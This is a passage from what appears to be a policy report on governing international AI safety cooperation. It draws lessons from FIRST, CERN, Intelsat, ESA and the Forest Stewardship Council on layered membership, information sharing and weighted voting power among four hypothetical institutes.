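FIRST grew out of the uncoordinated response to the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory's history, *1988 Morris worm*, reports that the worm destroyed no files but slowed systems to a crawl and did damage estimated in the millions of dollars. People across the network worked on the problem separately and, according to FIRST's own history, duplicated one another's efforts and produced conflicting solutions.

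The first remedy was to set up response teams. The CERT Coordination Center opened within weeks, and the US Department of Energy opened its own centre at Livermore in February 1989. More teams followed, each with its own funding and public to serve. In October 1989 a second worm, known as Wank, exposed the trouble they had working together across different languages, time zones and conventions. The teams founded FIRST the next year. In Vincent Ostrom's terms, the teams were already independent centres, and FIRST gave them a way to take account of one another.

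FIRST has a board, a steering committee and a secretariat that run the forum, but it "exercises no authority over the organization and operation of individual member teams." Each team decides what to report, which warnings to act on and how to repair its own systems. Each team's staff and tools belong to its employer.

Since nobody can order a team to share what it knows, the forum has to make sharing safe. William Scherlis, a founder of the first CERT, told Communications of the ACM that the idea was to create a venue where institutions could exchange information they might not want to make public. FIRST now maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling scheme for this purpose. The sender marks a warning red if only the named recipients may read it, amber if they may share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green if they may share it with the wider security community,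 and clear if anyone may have it. The labels have no legal force, but they work because a team that ignores them will soon stop receiving warnings.

For the same reason, FIRST is harder to join than many forums of this kind. A team that wants full membership needs two existing members as sponsors, and it has to assess its own maturity against a standard model and receive a site visit, according to FIRST's membership guide. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of these teams up to 2005, describes a close-knit community that struggled to keep up with attacks but couldn't easily trust newcomers who might have helped. Sponsorship lets trust spread from team to team, but it slows growth. The forum has still grown to more than 650 organisations in over 100 countries, which suggests that teams find membership useful but doesn't show how much damage the forum has prevented.

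Outside pressure has strained the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). In 2019 the United States tightened its export rules against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and FIRST suspended Huawei's team on legal advice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2019) attributed the difficulty to uncertainty over whether information passed between members counted as a restricted export. FIRST's executive director told FierceTelecom that incident responders should work to limit the effect of sanctions, and that companies such as Huawei should be able to take part. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended the team of Kaspersky, the Russian security company. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) objected that the decision damaged the trust the whole field depends on.

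A forum with no authority over its members can therefore still shut them out, and in Huawei's case the reason was a government's export law rather than a decision by the forum's members. A similar forum for AI incidents could face the same problem. Export rules might cover details of how a model helped someone break into a network, and those rules could change from one year to the next. Huawei's exclusion also affects how useful the forum's warnings are, because security holes in its equipment put networks far outside China at risk.

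### CERN, a laboratory with a treaty

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a much stronger legal foundation. Twelve European states signed a convention in 1953 that established it as an international organisation, and the convention came into force the next year. CERN owns its accelerators outright and employs the people who run them. Switzerland and France, whose border the site straddles, have granted it immunity from their courts, with limited exceptions. A creditor or an angry member could not get a court to put CERN in receivership, the way the Supreme Court of Mauritius did with AFRINIC.

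A council of the member states governs the laboratory. Each state may send two delegates, usually an official and a scientist, and has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, although the council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. The convention requires a two-thirds majority for more serious matters, such as choosing a director-general, and unanimity to admit a new member. A state can also stay out of a supplementary programme, in which case it pays nothing towards the programme and has no vote on it.

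CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over recent years. Germany contributes about a fifth of the total and Slovakia well under a hundredth, yet each has one vote. If the four institutes ran their cluster this way, A would pay 45 percent and D 10, as they have already agreed, and B, C and D could outvote A on everything. Whether A should accept that depends on the theory of voting weights, which needs separate treatment. CERN's large states have accepted it for seventy years. It is easier for them to accept because pure research rarely puts states' vital interests in conflict. CERN's convention also forbids work for military requirements and obliges the laboratory to make its results generally available, so a member that loses a vote can still use the research.

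CERN's member states still run their own laboratories and universities and decide how to spend the rest of their science budgets. The large detectors that record the collisions are joint projects of hundreds of institutes, which design and pay for many of the parts. Computing is even more dispersed, with data from the Large Hadron Collider going to some 170 centres in more than 40 countries. Each centre pledges a certain amount of processing and storage every year but owns its machines. People who cite CERN as a model for pooling AI computing power usually mean one big site, but CERN relies on a federation of centres for its own computing.

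There are also associate members and observers, neither of which can vote. An associate member pays at least a tenth of what it would owe as a full member. In return, it can send delegates to open council sessions, its firms can bid for some contracts, and its nationals can apply for some posts. Observers can attend open sessions and receive the papers. The United States became an observer in 1997, after agreeing to put $531 million into the collider and its detectors, and American physicists have been among the largest groups working there ever since.

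Russia was an observer at CERN when it invaded Ukraine, an associate member, in February 2022. On 8 March the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions, but it left existing ones in place. About a thousand scientists with Russian affiliations were then taking part in CERN's work. In June 2022 the council declared that it intended to let CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire at the end of their five-year terms in 2024, and it confirmed this in December 2023. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024.

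The delay gave other teams time to take over the detector parts that Russian institutes had built and were maintaining. In the meantime, the experimental collaborations disagreed about whether to name Russian institutes on their papers, and for about a year they held back from publishing in journals. They settled on listing the authors without the institutes. The roughly 500 specialists who still had a Russian affiliation at the end lost their access, while others had moved to institutes elsewhere and could stay.

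Although the council cut other ties with Russia, in 2024 it kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, which has several member states but depends mainly on Russian money. Ukraine objected strongly. Some physicists thought the council had gone too far against Russia, while others thought the Dubna agreement was a loophole.

CERN showed that a federated body can act under pressure. It took its first decision within two weeks, carried the policy through over nearly three years, and lost no member state. But Russia was the easiest kind of participant to remove, since an observer has no vote and the council had granted the status itself. A full member would be harder to remove. The convention lets two-thirds of the members expel a state that fails to meet its obligations under it, but waging war on another country is not obviously such a failure. Members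 can also leave voluntarily. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the laboratory kept operating in the meantime.

### Intelsat, a business that governments owned

Intelsat had more money at stake than CERN, and its founders divided power with that in mind. In the early 1960s the United States was the only Western country that could put a communications satellite into orbit, but it needed ground stations and willing operators in other countries to carry international telephone calls. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to represent the country in a global system. In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western states signed interim agreements to own the satellites jointly.

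Each member's votes depended on its investment. Comsat began with 61 percent, and its share would shrink as new countries joined, but never below 50.6 percent. Important decisions needed the votes of the largest investor plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others, so Comsat could block anything but needed some support to pass anything important. Comsat also managed the system, running the satellites from day to day. The other members disliked this arrangement, which roughly matches A's position in the four institutes' data centre.

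They got better terms in the permanent agreements, which came into force in 1973. Each country's ownership share now depended on how much it used the satellites. A country whose telephone company and broadcasters carried 5 percent of the traffic would put up about 5 percent of the capital and receive 5 percent of the return. Every member state had one vote in an assembly that dealt with general policy, while a board of governors with weighted votes ran the business.

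On the board, no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however large the investment. A substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their weight. An American governor with more than a third of the votes could block the first kind of majority but not the second. Management passed from Comsat to a director-general who answered to the organisation.

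Intelsat was a success by its own standards. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and had global coverage by July 1969, in time to carry pictures of the first moon landing. Its membership grew to more than 140 countries. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to roughly a quarter in the 1980s and about a fifth by the late 1990s.

Washington kept much of its influence over Intelsat. The agreements required members to consult Intelsat before setting up a separate international system, so that no rival would do it significant economic harm. But in 1984 President Reagan declared that separate systems were required in the national interest, and in 1988 the American company PanAmSat launched the first private international satellite. Undersea fibre-optic cables also took much of the telephone traffic. In 2000 Congress passed a law threatening to restrict Intelsat's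 access to the American market unless it became a private company. The members had already been moving toward privatisation, and on 18 July 2001 they transferred the satellites to a new company and became its shareholders. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure that poorer and remoter countries kept their connections. Private equity funds bought the company in 2005, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020.

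The United States never held a voting majority after 1973, but it didn't need one because it controlled the largest market and the permission to launch competitors. Its influence was much greater than its share of the board's votes suggested.

### Should an AI project copy Intelsat?

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider how several countries might jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and they think Intelsat deserves more attention as a model. Others usually compare such a project to CERN or the Manhattan Project, but MacAskill and Hadshar object that AGI would serve mainly commercial purposes, unlike particle physics or atomic bombs. Intelsat was commercial,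 strategically important and successful. They argue that it brought both the United States and its allies more than the United States could have achieved alone, and they offer it as a proof of concept to consider alongside the other models.

The 1964 agreements are a persuasive proof of concept. A leading power accepted limits on its votes in return for partners' money and cooperation, and agreed in advance to negotiate again once everyone knew more about the technology. The agreements were openly provisional, which probably made them easier to sign. The four institutes could likewise agree on rules for two years before attempting a permanent charter.

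The comparison is weaker on why the leader would share at all. A satellite link is useless until someone abroad builds the other end, so the United States needed partners from the start, whereas a country can use an AI model without any. Other countries can still offer chips, electricity, money or a promise not to race, but the leader might decide that it can get the first three without sharing and do without the promise. Comsat was also a new company in an industry that barely existed, while a joint AI project would have to buy out, merge with or compete with large firms that already have the models.

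Tying votes to use could also create a safety problem in an AI project. It makes sense in a business, because the heaviest users have the most interest in a reliable service. But an AI project's heaviest users might also have the most to lose from a delay, and they would have the most voting power when the board decided whether a model was too dangerous to release. The project would also face the risk of a member taking the model, since anyone with a copy of the weights has it. Intelsat's members didn't have this worry because a satellite in orbit can't be copied.

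Finally, Intelsat was protected from rivals only as long as its most powerful member wanted it to be. A joint AI project that relies on its members not to build competing models would have the same weakness, with more at stake.

### The four cases side by side

| | Internet registries | FIRST | CERN | Intelsat (1973–2001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the infrastructure? | Each registry owns its own systems; in ICANN's view, no registry owns the addresses | Each team's employer owns its tools; the forum owns little | The organisation owns the accelerators; institutes build and pay for much of the detectors and computing | The members jointly, in proportion to use |
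| What does the centre decide? | ICANN recognises registries; global policies need its agreement and that of all five | Who may join, and the forum's own affairs | Programme, budget, director-general and admission of states, mostly with one vote per state | Satellites, charges and investment, with votes weighted by use and capped at 40 percent |
| What do members keep? | Regional policy, fees and staff | Every decision about their own systems, and what to share | National laboratories and other research spending; the right to stay out of supplementary programmes | Domestic networks and ground stations; rival international systems only after consultation |
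| What happened under strain? | AFRINIC had no board from 2022 to 2025 but kept its service running; in November 2026 a petition to dissolve it was still pending | It suspended Huawei in 2019 because of US export rules, and Kaspersky in 2022 | It suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks and ended cooperation in November 2024, but kept its ties with Dubna | The United States allowed competitors from 1984 and pressed for privatisation, which followed in 2001 |

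## What forms can layered membership take?

Layered membership divides members into classes with different rights, duties and access. Observer status is a simple case, and CERN could suspend Russia within two weeks partly because Russia was only an observer. Organisations use layers when they want more participants than they're willing to trust with everything. They may rank members, classify information, divide work into projects, separate members by the interests they represent, or have several countries share one seat.

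### A ladder of rights

The most familiar arrangement is a ladder on which each step up brings more rights. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed one for a new network of government testing bodies, shortly before its first meeting in San Francisco. The Network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, started with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It had no formal procedure for deciding who could join or how to take decisions. The proposal had three layers:

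| Layer | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities, help run the Network, keep strong cybersecurity |
| Associate member | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups, use some shared resources, observe decisions | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
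| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | Join particular working groups or projects, use selected resources | Give expert advice and support work with the public |

A small secretariat would organise the work. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the United Kingdom and the United States, would hold permanent seats on it, and one to three other core members would join them in rotation.

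The ladder is meant to bring in more countries without slowing the most technical work. It also offers a way to include China, which develops some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) but which the United States might not want as a full partner. Adan and colleagues suggest that the Chinese government could be an associate. The United Kingdom did something similar at its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where it invited Chinese officials to some meetings and not others. If associate status went too far, the Network could admit particular institutions as observers, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used evaluation platform.

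Companies would be observers at most. They could help with subjects they know best, such as evaluation methods, but would not necessarily join a group that set the Network's priorities. The Network could require them to keep their existing voluntary safety commitments before admitting them. Adan and colleagues advised against having companies give the whole Network early access to unreleased models, because the information is too sensitive to spread widely and the Network cannot make a company cooperate.

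A single ladder of membership combines expertise, cybersecurity and trust, though a country can have one without the others. Associate status is for beginners, but the proposal also offers it to countries with plenty of expertise whose cybersecurity is weak or whose government the core members distrust. China would then have the same rights as a friendly country that had just hired its first AI specialists. The top level has a similar problem. Core members can use all shared resources, yet Adan and colleagues also think that methods for testing national security risks might be best kept among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. This would in practice create an unlisted fourth layer inside the core.

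### Classes of information

A group can avoid some of this by classifying the information instead of the members. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes should give the rest of the Network. Both countries have leading AI companies, so their institutes learn things that others can't easily find out.

Under Thurnherr's framework, an institute considers sharing an item only if doing so would build trust, add to other institutes' capacity or help members agree. It then asks whether the item is potentially sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance research into more capable AI or increase national security risks. If both answers are no, the institute shares the item by default. If either is a clear yes, it keeps the item from the Network for now, though it might still share it with a trusted ally.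 It decides all other cases individually.

Thurnherr calls the resulting classes "No Brainers", "High Trust" and the "Gray Area":

- The No Brainers include definitions of an AI incident, standards for evaluation and risk management, test software such as Inspect, and lessons about how to set up an institute.
- The Gray Area includes unfinished research, forecasts of what future models will be able to do, detailed evaluation methods, and most test results for models already on the market.
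- High Trust information includes model weights, access to unreleased models, test results that a company's rivals could see before release, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

Some items change class over time. Test results for an unreleased model are High Trust until the company releases the model, when they move to the Gray Area. Detailed methods are in the Gray Area because someone with bad intentions could use the same techniques that testers use to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. Thurnherr also worries that companies with no legal duty to share information may stop sharing it if an institute passes it on too freely.

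Anyone can already download Inspect, so a country doesn't need to join the Network to get it, and High Trust information stays out of the Network. Membership therefore makes the most difference in the Gray Area, where the framework gives the least guidance. Thurnherr acknowledges that the framework's categories are broad and that narrower ones would settle more of the unclear cases.

Any such scheme is likely to err towards secrecy. Officials will be blamed if a file they share later leaks, but they will rarely hear about the harm another country could have avoided had they shared it. The High Trust class also contains some of the information other governments would most want, since a warning about a dangerous model is most useful before its release. Members could partly correct this bias with a deadline. For example, a Gray Area item might go to every member after 60 days unless the institute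 holding it gave a written reason for keeping it back.

### Projects that members can decline

The European Space Agency (ESA) lets each member state decide how much to take part in its work. The United Nations' text of the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975) divides that work into mandatory activities, which include the science programme and basic research, and optional ones, such as building particular satellites and rockets. Every state pays for the mandatory activities in proportion to its national income. Each state has one vote in the council but can't vote on matters that concern only an optional programme it hasn't joined.

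States join an optional programme by default. Once the council accepts the programme, a state that doesn't want to take part has three months to declare that it isn't interested, according to a copy of *Annex III*, the convention's detailed rules, on the website of the Japanese space agency, JAXA. The remaining states then agree on a budget, a timetable and each country's share. A state that stayed out can join later on terms it agrees with the participants, and a participant can leave if costs rise more than 20 percent above the agreed budget.

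ESA reports that optional programmes receive about 80 percent of what member states pay, so most of the agency's work depends on these choices. *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), ESA's list of pledges from the November 2025 ministerial meeting, shows how widely members' choices can differ. Germany pledged €885 million to the new phase of the exploration programme, Italy €835 million and Estonia €1.5 million. Romania pledged nothing and remained a full member. Spain alone paid for a €325 million part of an Earth observation programme, which makes that part close to a national project within ESA.

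When members choose which projects to fund, some projects tend to be left short of money. The exploration programme ended the meeting €797 million short of its €3,773 million budget, while states pledged €92.6 million to InCubed, a much smaller Earth observation programme with a budget of €60 million. ESA's *The European Space Agency explained* (2025) states that each country gets back industrial contracts worth roughly what it contributes, so a government choosing a programme is also choosing work for its own companies. The pledges therefore don't show that InCubed was more useful.

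Making an activity mandatory doesn't guarantee it enough money either. ESA's members must agree unanimously on the five-year budget for science and basic activities, so the most reluctant government can hold the others back. De Selding made this criticism in *European Space Agency science gets the short end again* after the November 2022 ministerial meeting, when the science directorate "came away with crumbs." If the four institutes copied ESA, they would probably find money for tests that addressed their ministers' current concerns. They would have more trouble paying for software maintenance and the cluster's security, so those belong in the mandatory part, preferably with a budget that one member can't block.

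### Chambers for different interests

Members may also want different things because they do different work. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, sets standards for responsible forestry and puts its label on wood and paper that meet them. Its members include timber companies, environmental groups, and social and Indigenous organisations. FSC's *Governance* describes three chambers, economic, environmental and social, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, the votes are split equally between members from richer countries (the "North") and poorer countries (the "South").

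The chambers let FSC admit any number of members without upsetting the balance between interests. If a hundred more timber companies from the North joined, each northern company's vote would count for less, but the economic chamber would still have a third of the total. An older edition of FSC's *Statutes* also limits individual members together to 10 percent of the votes in each half-chamber, so they can't outvote the organisations however many of them join.

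A motion needs two-thirds of the votes overall and a majority in every chamber, according to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*. Each chamber therefore has a veto. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* gives examples from the 2022 assembly in Bali. One motion would have required companies to trace wood, making it harder to pass off uncertified wood as certified. It won 74 percent of the total vote, but 54 percent of the economic chamber opposed it. That chamber has a third of the votes, so its opponents of the motion, with about 18 percent of the total, were enough to defeat it. Another motion would have required companies that advertised a certain FSC certificate to handle some certified wood. It failed with 69 percent support because 74 percent of the economic chamber voted against it.

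Earthsight, a campaign group that wants governments to stop relying on FSC's label, takes a less favourable view of the chambers than its own figures support. It counts a third motion as vetoed, but that motion had only 52 percent support overall and would have failed the two-thirds test anyway. At the same assembly, 73 percent of the economic chamber backed a proposal that Earthsight believed would let FSC expel its critics. The social and environmental chambers blocked it, so the veto protected critics as well as companies that opposed stricter rules.

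In the tracing case, the veto caused a delay and a softer measure. In October 2025, three years after the defeat in Bali, FSC's members voted in Panama to draw up a roadmap for a digital system that would check the volumes of certified material (FSC, 2025). They did not yet require such a system. FSC's *Voices from the General Assembly* (2025) mentions possible implementation by 2030, after a review in 2028.

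Someone also has to decide which chamber each member belongs to. A consultant who works for both timber companies and conservation charities could plausibly join more than one, and the Panama assembly passed a motion on criteria for assigning new members. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* also lists a proposal for a fourth chamber, for Indigenous members, but FSC did not include it among the motions it reported as passed. With equal votes for each chamber, a fourth would have cut each existing chamber's share from a third to a quarter. Existing groups in any organisation that divides votes this way have the same reason to resist adding another.

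An AI safety body with a company chamber would have the same weakness. The companies' consent to its rules should help with compliance, but a majority of companies could block a rule that everyone else wanted. Adan and colleagues' proposal avoids this by letting companies take part in working groups but not vote.

### One seat for several countries

A country doesn't necessarily need its own institute to take part in safety testing. Adan and colleagues think it might be wasteful for every country to build one, and mention regional institutes, each representing several countries, as an alternative. The Network already had an example in the European Union. Germany and Italy took part only through the EU, while France also had its own seat. *Safer together*, an article from the think tank The Future Society, recommends the EU's place in the Network as a model for other regions and suggests that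 the Network collaborate with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that an Oxford workshop also discussed regional institutes.

Pooled testing can save money and help keep test questions secret. If one regional institute runs a test for ten countries, one organization holds the questions instead of ten, so a leak is much less likely as long as only the institute's staff can see them.

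In return, the countries lose some of their say, because those sharing a seat normally have to take a single position. Suppose a regional institute tests models in the region's three largest languages. A small member whose people speak a fourth language may never learn whether a model's safeguards work in that language, and it can't raise the issue in the wider body unless its neighbours agree. Large countries can avoid this by also keeping their own seat, as France did, but then they are represented twice. A fair rule would make each country choose between its own seat and a share in the regional one.

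A regional institute may also have powers that worry companies. The EU's AI Office can regulate them, but most other members of the Network had no comparable authority. Adan and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies might prefer to choose which institutes they deal with instead of opening their models to the whole Network.

### How members move between layers

Countries will accept junior membership more readily if they can see a path to full membership. Slovenia took more than sixteen years to get from its first agreement with ESA in May 2008 to full membership on 1 January 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *Enlargement of the European Space Agency*. A country can become a full member without first being an associate, but associates get some practical benefits in the meantime, such as the right of their companies to bid for contracts.

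The conditions for promotion should be specific enough for a country to know whether it has met them. Adan and colleagues make an "established" safety institute a condition for core membership, but that could mean 200 engineers or a small office in a ministry. A clearer rule might require a pass in a named security audit, a contribution to two joint tests and a year of paid dues. Clear rules also create a diplomatic problem, because a government that fails a published test can't claim that it preferred to be an associate.

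A probation period lets members test each other before they commit. Adan and colleagues would try out Chinese institutions and companies in working groups set up for a single project, so that if the cooperation failed, the group would end with the project. FSC's older statutes set out a more formal process. An applicant needs letters of support from two members, as in FIRST. If the board approves, the applicant joins provisionally and FSC publishes its name. Existing members then have six months to object, and an objection needs written evidence and the backing of at least two members. The general assembly confirms the admission, or votes on it if there has been an objection.

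An organization can demote a member more easily under an automatic rule than by making an accusation. Under ESA's convention, a state loses its vote in the council when it owes more than a year's contributions. Two-thirds of the members can restore the vote if they think the state fell behind for reasons beyond its control. FSC's statutes suspend a member's voting rights after five months of unpaid dues and end its membership after two years, once it has had a final month to pay. FSC members must also report changes that might put them in the wrong chamber, such as an environmental group starting a timber business.

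Expulsion for misconduct takes longer. In FSC, a board member, or an ordinary member supported by two others, can start the process. The accused member has a month to answer and can take the case to the general assembly if the board still wants to expel it.

These penalties work for votes and money but not for secrets, because an expelled institute still knows them. Members should therefore serve their longest probation before they get access to secrets, even if they can vote from their first day.

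If only core members can promote others to the core, they have a reason to keep it small, because each newcomer dilutes their votes. One remedy is to have an outside auditor check whether a candidate country meets the conditions for promotion. A country that does is then promoted automatically unless two-thirds of the core members object. They could still refuse a country they distrusted, but they would have to do so openly.

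### Are poorer countries permanent juniors?

Critics of tiers can point to a circular problem in the 2024 proposal. A poor country can't become a core member without an established institute, and it is harder to establish one without the tools and experience that core members share. Meanwhile, richer countries make the decisions and hold the permanent seats in the secretariat. *Safer together* also warns against the United Nations relying so heavily on the Network's advice that countries without institutes lose influence.

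The usual defence of layered membership is that a single tier would be worse. Requiring everyone to meet the core standard would shut out the poor country, while giving everyone full access regardless of security would make secrets less safe for all. Suppose the four institutes gave their test questions to two newcomers with weak security, each with a 20 percent chance of a leak in a year. The chance of a year without a leak would fall from the earlier 81 percent to 52 percent. Companies might also respond by telling every institute less.

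This is a good argument for limiting access to secrets, but not for withholding votes on other matters. A country doesn't need a secure server to help decide what counts as an AI incident or which languages to test. FSC gives its Southern members half of each chamber's votes, however few or poor they are. According to the FSC membership page, fees also depend on whether a member is in the North or the South. Kenya was one of the Network's ten original members, so a lower-income country can be a member from the start.

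Adan and colleagues suggest a joint fund that could help members take part when they can't afford it themselves. If the fund also covered security improvements, a poor country could qualify for access to more sensitive material. But a country that the core members distrust for political reasons could pass every audit and still be refused a higher tier of membership. More funding won't change that, and the members should be honest about it from the start.

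### Two kinds of layer for the four institutes

The four institutes could let members choose which projects to join, as ESA does, and combine this with security classes for information. All four would belong to a common programme that covers the cluster, software maintenance and incident definitions. Suppose A, B and D also want to develop new cyber tests, but C doesn't. An outside auditor checks the security of all four institutes, and only D fails.

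| Institute | In the cyber programme? | Passed the audit? | What it can do in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Vote, read the questions and see the scores |
| B | Yes | Yes | Vote, read the questions and see the scores |
| C | No | Yes | Nothing for now, and it pays nothing |
| D | Yes | No | Vote and see the scores, but not read the questions |

C has better security but no vote on the cyber tests, while D has a vote but can't read them. All four members still vote in the common programme. A single ranking of members couldn't represent this arrangement, because it would have to put either C above D or D above C.

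D again has to trust questions it can't read, but it could nominate a reviewer whom A and B also trust. The reviewer could read the questions at B's office and tell D whether they were good. The programme could also pay for some of D's security improvements. If D then passed a second audit, it would get access to the questions without another vote by A and B.

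## How should votes, costs and access be divided among members?

The four institutes have agreed that all of them will vote on the common programme, but they have not decided how many votes each will have or how many are needed to pass a decision. A pays 45 percent of the bill and will probably want votes in proportion to payment, while D would do better if each institute had one vote. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe the same argument between states, in which rich states demand more power because they pay more and poor states appeal to sovereign equality.

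### How many members should have to agree?

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, examines how a person would choose a group's voting rule without knowing which side of its future votes they will be on. The person has to weigh the harm from decisions that go against their interests against the time and effort of reaching agreement. The harm falls as more members have to agree, and disappears when everyone must. The effort rises steeply as the rule approaches unanimity, because each member can hold out for most of the gain when everyone's consent is required. Under a lower threshold, the others can turn to someone else if one member asks for too much. The best rule minimizes the combined harm and effort.

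Suppose one institute expects the following costs from joint decisions:

| Institutes that must agree | Harm from unwelcome decisions about the queue | Cost of reaching agreement | Total for the queue | Total if the harm is four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 31 | 121 |
| 2 | 14 | 3 | 17 | 59 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 26 |
| 4 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The best rule for the queue is that three institutes must agree. The best rule for a decision that could do four times the harm, such as selling the cluster, is unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock likewise conclude that a group should have several thresholds, with near-unanimity for decisions that could take away a member's rights. They see nothing special about a simple majority, but a threshold of half or less has a practical defect, because A and B could adopt one queue while C and D adopted another.

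The voting rule also affects whether the institutes should decide jointly at all. Suppose separate machines with separate queues would cost this institute 15. A joint queue would cost it 17 if two institutes can decide, 11 if three must agree, and 18 if all four must agree. Of these rules, only the requirement that three agree makes the joint queue worthwhile. An institute could therefore reasonably support sharing in principle but refuse to join until it knows the voting rule.

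Buchanan and Tullock admit that their reasoning fails where members can predict a lasting coalition that has an advantage from the start. This limitation is serious here because A already knows it is the largest payer and D knows it is the smallest, so each will favour rules that suit its position. D's leverage is greatest before it signs, since the founding agreement needs all four institutes and later decisions may not.

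They also assume that members obey the result, which sovereign states may not do. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, by Maggi and Morelli (2006), drops this assumption. In their model nobody can enforce a collective decision, so a country that loses a vote complies only if staying in the system is worth more to it than getting its way this time. Unanimity avoids the problem because no country has to carry out a decision it opposed. This may help explain why unanimity is so common. *Balancing design objectives*, by Blake and Payton (2015), classified the founding rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations. About 45 percent chose equal votes with some form of majority rule, 35 percent chose unanimity and 20 percent chose weighted votes.

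For the cluster, how much agreement a decision needs depends largely on who has to carry it out. If the board votes to change the queue, the operator makes the change and D can't do much about it. If the board decides that all four institutes must publish their incident reports, D can refuse to publish. A majority is enough for decisions the operator carries out, but decisions the institutes carry out need the agreement of every institute that has to act.

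### How much power do votes give?

Under weighted voting, members cast unequal numbers of votes, often in proportion to what they pay. In the cluster, A would have 45 votes, B 30, C 15 and D 10. But a member's influence isn't necessarily proportional to its votes. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the example of three members with 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes. Any two of them make a majority, so all three have the same power.

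The Banzhaf index measures power of this kind. Lionel Penrose first proposed the idea in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. To calculate it, list every coalition that has enough votes to win. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. A member's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members:

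β<sub>i</sub> = η<sub>i</sub> / (η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + … + η<sub>n</sub>)

Here η<sub>i</sub> is the number of winning coalitions in which member *i* is critical. With a threshold of 51, A and B win together with 75 votes, and both are critical because neither can win alone. A, B and C also win, with 90 votes, but only A is critical, because A can win with either B or C, while B and C have only 45 votes without A.

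The table lists the winning coalitions under five rules, with the critical members in brackets. The last four columns give each institute's share of the power in percent.

| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | AB (both), AC (both), AD (both), BCD (all), ABC (A), ABD (A), ACD (A), ABCD (none) | 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 60 | AB (both), AC (both), ABC (A), ABD (A, B), ACD (A, C), ABCD (A) | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
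| 70 | AB (both), ABC (A, B), ABD (A, B), ACD (all), ABCD (A) | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 75 | AB (both), ABC (A, B), ABD (A, B), ABCD (A, B) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 75, from at least three members | ABC (all), ABD (all), ABCD (A, B) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

At a threshold of 51, B has three times as many votes as D but no more power. At 60 and at 75, D's ten votes give it no power, because no coalition ever needs them. The same happened to Luxembourg, which had votes in the Council of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972 but could never affect the result, as Petróczy (2025) recounts in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*.

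A threshold of 70 brings power closest to what the institutes pay. Petróczy looked for a similar threshold for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has 191 members. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes on the IMF's Board of Governors, but at the usual threshold of 50 percent it has 23.26 percent of the power. At 58 percent, its power would be 16.93 percent, almost the same as its share of the votes. Members may find it easier to change a threshold than to renegotiate everyone's votes.

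However, a higher threshold makes it harder to pass anything. In the IMF, only about 26 percent of all possible coalitions could pass a decision at a 58 percent threshold, compared with roughly half at a bare majority. The four institutes can form 16 coalitions, including the empty one. Eight of them win at a threshold of 51, five at 70, four at 75, and three under the last rule in the table.

That rule is a double majority, which requires both enough weighted votes and enough separate members. It stops A and B from deciding everything by themselves. C and D can now block a proposal together, though neither can do so alone. A plain threshold of 76 votes would currently have the same effect, since A and B have 75 between them. But if B's share rose to 33 and C's fell to 12, A and B would have 78 votes and could meet that threshold alone. Under the double majority, they would still need a third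 member.

The two thresholds in a double majority have to be chosen together. If the institutes required 51 votes from at least three members, the 51-vote threshold would have no effect, because any three of them have at least 55. Each institute would have 25 percent of the power, as if each had one vote and three had to agree. A should understand before it signs that this would put it in the same position as CERN's largest contributors.

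### Are all coalitions equally likely?

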